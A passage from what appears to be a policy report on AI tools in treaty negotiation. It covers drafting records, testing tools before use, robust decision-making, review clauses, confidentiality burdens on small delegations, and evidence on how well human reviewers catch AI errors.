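| Assumptions | The conditions behind any number | Waste grows by 2% a year from 2026; every port can borrow to build |
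| Alternatives produced and discarded | Each distinct option and the reason for dropping it | Lower target for poorer states (too complex); building fund first (outside the mandate); fee on ships (penholder's capital objected); voluntary standard (too weak) |
| Human changes | Every change of substance | Raised the target from 70% to 80%; replaced "should" with "shall" |
| Responsible official | A named person who can answer questions | The penholder's legal adviser |

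The entry on human changes shows that the figure of 80 per cent came from an official, not the model. The official raised it from 70, so delegates should ask that official why instead of arguing about the forecast. The entry on discarded alternatives lists an option that a poorer state can ask the penholder to restore.

A delegate can also test the assumptions. If waste grows by 4 per cent a year instead of 2, ports will receive about 12 per cent more in 2032 than forecast (1.04⁶ ÷ 1.02⁶ = 1.12). Facilities built to take 80 per cent of the forecast waste would then take only 71 per cent of the actual amount.

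The record should cover any number, list of options, summary or operative wording that a model supplied and that delegates will rely on. It need not cover spelling corrections or translation. A dishonest drafter could still leave out an embarrassing alternative, but the omission would be riskier if drafters deposited the full session log with the secretariat, which would open it only in a dispute.

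### Testing a tool before using it

A record of what a model did does not show how well it performs. Of the 12 evaluations of AI in foreign policy that Pozniak and Sania found, seven used stand-ins for real foreign policy, such as the board game Diplomacy. The other five studied real-world foreign policy but were too varied to compare easily. The field also lacks shared public data from real diplomatic work, because states are least willing to release the records that would make the best tests.

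Pozniak and Sania recommend starting from a specific task instead of asking whether a model is good at diplomacy. Evaluators would write a "task card" that defines the task and the human's role. The card would also list which results they can score directly, which need expert judgement and which nobody can settle. For a tool that lists policy options, they would check whether the list covers the main trade-offs and is legally feasible. For one that reviews draft language, they would check its citations, how it handles ambiguous wording and whether it sends difficult clauses to a person.

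A secretariat considering a tool to summarise resolutions could test it on 60 paragraphs that contain the phrase "within existing resources" and count how often the summary drops the phrase. Even if the tool made no errors, its true error rate could be above zero. If that rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of no errors in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 60 tests, that chance is still 5 per cent when p is about 4.9 per cent, so a tool that drops the phrase nearly one time in 20 could still pass. Ruling out an error rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 tests without an error.

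The secretariat should also test people without the tool, the tool alone, and people with the tool, as Pozniak and Sania suggest. A tool that loses 3 per cent of qualifiers in its summaries could still be better than a tired diplomat who loses 10 per cent. The supplier may change the model, so the secretariat needs to repeat the tests with each new version.

All parties should be able to run the tool themselves, as ministries could with RAINS. Opposing sides can sometimes use one model jointly. For a commercial model, the secretariat could pay for equal access. If the inputs are secret, outsiders could test the system without taking the data away, in a secure setting that Pozniak and Sania call an audit sandbox.

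An outside team could try to reproduce any important number before it enters the zero draft. Language models often give different answers to the same request, so the team would need to compare many answers. It would also need the original outputs, because suppliers withdraw old models. Replication can catch calculation errors but not assumptions that everyone shares. For example, four groups reproduced the lowest climate pathway, but all four relied on the same unproven carbon removal technology.

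### Protecting the option set

The simplest protection is for drafters to note their own ideas before they open a language model, as in the earlier example of funding clauses. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested a related approach with 199 people who had AI help on a nutrition task. Some designs made people think before they accepted the AI's advice, for example by asking for their own decision first. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the advice just came with an explanation, but they still followed some of it. They also rated the most effective designs least favourably. Drafters would probably resent the extra step too, particularly near a deadline, so a chair might require it only for the most disputed clauses.

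A second model widens the list only if it tends to produce different options, as the ten-delegation example showed. If both models produce the same three clauses in response to a trial request, the second adds reading time but no new options.

Modellers can also publish a list of what their model cannot represent and place it beside the results. On a chart of plastic policies, the label "chemical safety: not calculated" would stop delegates from reading a missing bar as a zero. The plastics tool's developers gave a similar warning in their guide, but nobody has tested whether such warnings change what delegates discuss. Listing the gaps takes little work, but opponents could use a long list to dismiss a sound result, so each entry should state which conclusions the gap affects.

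### Choosing an option that works in many futures

Robust decision-making suits problems for which people can't agree on the probabilities. Analysts use a model to run each option through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find the ones in which it fails, and revise it to do better there. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) described the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, written at the American research institute RAND. Workman and colleagues, the critics of cheapest-plan climate modelling, also want to move from optimisation to robustness.

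One common measure is regret, which is how much more an option costs in a given future than the best option for that future. For option a in future s:

regret(a, s) = cost(a, s) − lowest cost of any option in s

In the invented example below, a port must choose how much waste capacity to build. The costs, in millions of dollars, include construction and pollution.

| Option | Slow growth in waste | Expected growth | Fast growth | Largest regret |
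|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small facility | 40 | 60 | 140 | 40 |
| Large facility | 90 | 90 | 100 | 50 |
| Small facility with room to expand | 55 | 70 | 110 | 15 |

The expandable facility is not the cheapest option in any of these futures, so a model that searched for the lowest cost in a single future would not select it. But it never costs over 15 million more than the cheapest option. Negotiators could draft the clause to require ports to reserve land now and build more if waste passes a set level.

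Choosing the option with the smallest regret gives a lot of weight to bad futures, even unlikely ones. If fast growth has a probability below about 29 per cent and the other two futures are equally likely, the small facility is cheaper on average. The method also can't select an option that nobody put into the model, and many delegations don't have the analysts it requires.

The US Bureau of Reclamation used robust decision-making in a study of the Colorado River, completed in 2012 with the seven states that share the water. Analysts tested the supply in thousands of futures and looked for investments that helped in many of them. Governments with competing interests can therefore use the method together. But the participants were not negotiating a binding text, so the study offers little evidence about whether the method helps governments agree on one.

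### Review clauses

A review clause sets a date or an event at which parties must reconsider a rule. It limits how long a rule based on a bad forecast can bind them and lets them return to options they rejected.

The best precedent is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer. It originally required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, a group of industrial chemicals, by the end of the century. It also required the parties to reassess the controls at least every four years from 1990. In 1990 the parties agreed that industrialised countries would end their use of these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Such adjustments bind existing parties without another round of ratification, which can take years.

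The clause made faster cuts easier but doesn't fully explain them, since the scientific evidence had also grown stronger and companies were developing substitutes. A review can also weaken a rule, and companies may delay investment if they expect a lower target. Each review takes up small delegations' time.

The clause should therefore specify what happens if the parties can't agree. In the ports example, they could review the 80 per cent target in 2030 and keep it unless they adopt a new one. If the target lapsed without agreement, a state that wanted no target could end it by blocking the talks. The parties could start the review from the model record, comparing its 2 per cent growth assumption with actual waste and reconsidering the four discarded options.

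### Confidentiality and small delegations

Diplomats have good reason to object to publishing everything they ask a model. A list of discarded alternatives could reveal what a government would accept if its first proposal failed. The duty to disclose should therefore begin only when a government sends a text or figure to other states, and it should not cover private briefings.

Even then, the penholder could publish the record in two stages. With the draft, they would publish the system, task, sources, assumptions, human changes and responsible official, removing any confidential instructions. The discarded alternatives would stay sealed until after the talks, perhaps for the 6 to 12 months that Cafiero and colleagues propose for publishing successive drafts. But other delegations would then learn about a missing option too late to ask for it. Chairs and secretariats act for everyone, so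 they have a weaker claim to this delay than a single state does.

The burden on small delegations depends mostly on the fixed workload. Suppose the small and large missions in the earlier working-time example both use AI, and each amendment now needs a record that takes 15 minutes to complete.

| Amendments each mission can prepare | Small mission | Large mission |
|---|---|---|
| No records | 8 | 56 |
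| 15 minutes per record | 6 | 44 |
| 15 minutes per record, plus 2 hours to learn the system | 4 | 43 |

The records reduce both missions' output by similar proportions, but the two hours of training are a far greater burden on the small one. Software could fill in the version, date, request and sources. Negotiators could also start by requiring records only from chairs, secretariats and the sponsors of full drafts. A small mission would then mostly read records written by others, which would save some of the time it would otherwise spend working out where a number came from.

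### How much human reviewers catch

Resolution 80/251 calls for effective human oversight of the UN's AI tools, and the Commission assures the public that it already has oversight. Studies of reviewers suggest that having a person check the output may achieve little.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

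| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct when the suggestion was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 20 |
| Moderate | 81 | 25 |
| High | 82 | 46 |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Diplomats may do better, because they can discuss a clause for days and have opponents looking for mistakes. But a delegate who reads only a summary can't see what it left out, whereas a radiologist has the scan. The experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with slanted assistants showed a similar problem with writing tools.

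*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall tended to be largest on decisions, and the combination did better on tasks that involved creating content. Drafting involves both, so a delegate may get more from a model by using it to suggest wording than by using it to judge whether that wording is acceptable.

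Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people often cannot do the checking the policies require. The policies can then make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame to the person overseeing it. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the system and to show beforehand that its oversight works.

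A secretariat could gather that evidence by planting errors, much as airport security services add images of weapons to X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. Before reviewers check a generated draft, a colleague could insert ten false citations or changed verbs and keep a list. If the reviewers find only six, they are probably also missing a good share of the model's own mistakes, though those may be easier or harder to spot. The colleague would have to remove every planted error before the text went out, and the exercise would leave less time for the review itself. The secretariat could enter the number of planted errors found in the model record, beside the responsible official's name.
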